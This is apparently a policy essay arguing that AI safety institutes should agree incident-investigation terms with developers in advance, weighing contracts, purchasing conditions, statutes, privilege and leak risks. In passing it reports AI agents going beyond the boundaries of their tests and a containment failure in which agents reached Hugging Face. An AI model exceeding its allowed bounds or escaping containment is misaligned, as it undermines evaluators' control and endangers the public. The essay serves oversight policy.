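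> *Second body.* If an incident happens in the institute's own test, or involves a product its parent department uses, another body named in advance will lead the inquiry. The institute will hand over its records, and its staff may be witnesses.

More than one organisation has had failures in outside tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two external testing partners had found model activity that went beyond the boundaries of their tests. Britain's second body could consist of an independent chair and METR's staff under a standing contract. This arrangement could shorten delays like the one after the UK institute's July test.

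The trigger has to be narrow, preferably covering only the product that failed. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for both the institute and AI in public services, so if the clause covered every supplier to the government, the institute might have to hand over most of its cases.

The terms should also cover how investigations are funded. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Developers could pay an annual fee into a common fund, so that investigators would not have to ask the company under investigation for money or free credits.

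### What it costs to say no

| Form of obligation | Cost of refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding promise | Bad publicity and the loss of the institute's feedback | A company may prefer both to disclosure |
| Contract | Damages or an agreed daily sum, and possibly a court order | The government has to sue |
| Condition of government purchasing | Present or future public contracts | It has no hold on a company that sells little to the government |
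| Statutory duty | Fines, and under some laws prosecution of managers | It needs a legislature, and is hard to enforce abroad |

An invented example shows how a company might compare these costs. A developer has worldwide revenue of £10 billion a year, and its lawyers expect that releasing certain transcripts would add £200 million to its bill for lawsuits. Under a contract that charged £100,000 for each day of refusal, it would owe £9 million after 90 days. Losing its government business would cost it £40 million in profit. Under a statute like the Online Safety Act, with a maximum fine of 10 per cent of revenue, it could owe £1 billion, but regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the fine were either £1 billion or nothing, the company would expect to save money by complying only if it put the chance of the fine above 20 per cent.

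A company that thought only about money might pay the contractual penalty and withhold its transcripts. The government could ask for a larger daily penalty, but an English court won't enforce one that is out of all proportion to the government's legitimate interest in the records. A court order is more useful, because managers who defy one risk punishment for contempt, and a judge can order a company to preserve evidence within days, before a full trial. To get such an order, the government needs a binding duty to preserve the evidence.

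A purchasing condition acts faster because the government can decline to buy. It works best before the government depends on the product. Once a benefits office relies on a developer's model, cancelling the contract would hurt claimants as well as the developer. The government could also abuse this power, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a supply chain risk will make developers wary of it. A condition that covered only cooperation with incident inquiries and let suppliers appeal would be easier to defend.

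Governments also have leverage when a company needs their permission. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI in return for allowing it to restructure. One requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Such opportunities are rare, so a government that wants crisis clauses should have a draft ready for the next one.

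### Would developers leave?

Critics of detailed terms fear that developers will abandon voluntary testing if they must also accept intrusive investigations. The institutes would then lose access to unreleased models and the chance to find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. That would matter, given the repairs that followed the institutes' tests in 2025.

The best reply to this objection is to keep the two agreements separate, so that a developer could decline the crisis clauses and still send models for testing. The institute could publish a list of signatories, which would put some pressure on those who refused, and customers such as banks and hospitals could ask for a signature in their own contracts. Developers have also accepted more scrutiny than the objection predicts. For example, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access though no law required it. However, that was during a period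 of intense public pressure, which may not last.

### Lawsuits and leaks

A developer's lawyers would worry about losing legal privilege. In most American federal courts, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a government agency can't then withhold it from people who sue the company, even if the agency promised confidentiality. English courts are more willing to let a company share such a document for a limited purpose without losing privilege.

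Most of what an investigator needs, such as transcripts, isn't privileged, and plaintiffs can usually demand the same records. The agreement could exclude legal advice and leave the institute to do its own analysis, so it wouldn't need the reports that forensic firms write for the company's lawyers.

That answers the point about privilege but not the one about lawsuits. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An engineer's frank interview about an ignored warning would be useful evidence for such a claim. US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages cases, but a contract can't do the same for reports on AI incidents. Until legislators change the law, cooperation would probably increase a developer's legal costs.

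Leaks are easier to guard against. Reuters reports that the companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. An institute could accept a similar rule, so that an investigator who had read Anthropic's training records couldn't join Google DeepMind the next month. It should refuse to let company employees watch, because witnesses wouldn't speak freely in front of them. A record of which files investigators opened would deter theft nearly as well. No measure eliminates the risk, but both institutes have already handled models with their safeguards removed, and these are about as sensitive as anything in an incident file.

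### Terms that favour the investigated

A company that helps write the rules will try to write them in its own favour, and OpenAI's November agreements are good evidence of this. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, recalled that he had watched assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why the talks were needed after Altman's public promise. "Nobody had a good answer," he wrote in a post quoted by thezvi. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

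But terms that aren't negotiated early often have to be negotiated during a crisis. METR negotiated that way and got six days, fixed dates and no access to the main model. The institutes could also bargain from a stronger position than a non-profit can. They could publish the draft, take comments from outsiders and offer every developer the same text, so that a company seeking a weaker term would have to ask for it openly. They could build on standards such as AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions.

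### The case for legislation

The most serious objection is that governments should legislate instead of negotiating. In August, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a strong case for federal action. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, argued that the Hugging Face attack had exposed deep flaws in both the developers' security and the regulation of AI. A summary from a Mexican university, Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Out of Bounds*, lists the main remedies as enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing, and stronger evaluation mandates.

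These recommendations address problems that crisis clauses don't. Better containment might have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face and made an investigation unnecessary. A duty to report testing breaches would fill a gap in the state laws, which arguably didn't cover the July attack. The duty would apply to every developer, including any that refused to sign an agreement.

A report to the government still doesn't give investigators a working copy of the model or establish who may publish what they find. The investigative power LawAI wants would come closer to meeting those needs. LawAI also asks for more insight into how companies use their models internally, and for a government response capability to be in place before the next major incident. A good statute would have to deal with liability safe harbours and the danger that someone might abuse a reporting system, both of which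 CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* lists among the subjects of a CSIS discussion of Mehta's paper.

Legislation would handle compulsion and lawsuits better than an agreement would, but a government can sign an agreement while a bill is still in committee. A year of using the agreement would also show legislators whether 24 hours is enough time to produce transcripts. The risk is that politicians will treat the agreement as a substitute for legislation. NPR reported that the White House accord in September came with a signal that no regulation would follow for now. An institute should therefore present crisis clauses as temporary and let any stronger law override them.

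### The weakest premise

The argument for agreeing terms in advance began with the claim that no company knows, before a failure, whether it will be the one investigated. By late 2026 that was already doubtful for the largest developers, which had disclosed dozens of incidents. OpenAI was also searching its old records for more. A company in that position will think more about how a clause could burden it than about how the clause could protect it from a rival's mistakes. The claim that companies bargain harder after a failure has held up better, given the limits OpenAI put on METR's inquiry and the lawsuits that followed.

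The argument takes for granted that a company will keep its word when doing so becomes expensive, and this is its weakest premise. Altman promised employee-level access in September, but two months later OpenAI signed an agreement for much less access and faced no penalty. His pledge wasn't a contract, so the episode shows only that non-binding promises are unreliable. A contract should hold better, but the hypothetical developer with £200 million at stake could still find it cheaper to break one.

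Governments should therefore get as much cooperation as they can before anything goes wrong. Before it has a particular failure to hide, a developer can give the institute a hash of each model's weights on release day, sign the data sharing agreement, change its customer contracts and test the secure connection. It can also give the institute permanent permission to publish any refusal to cooperate. Investigators would still need the company's help after a failure to get transcripts and interviews, so a court order or a statute matters most for those duties.
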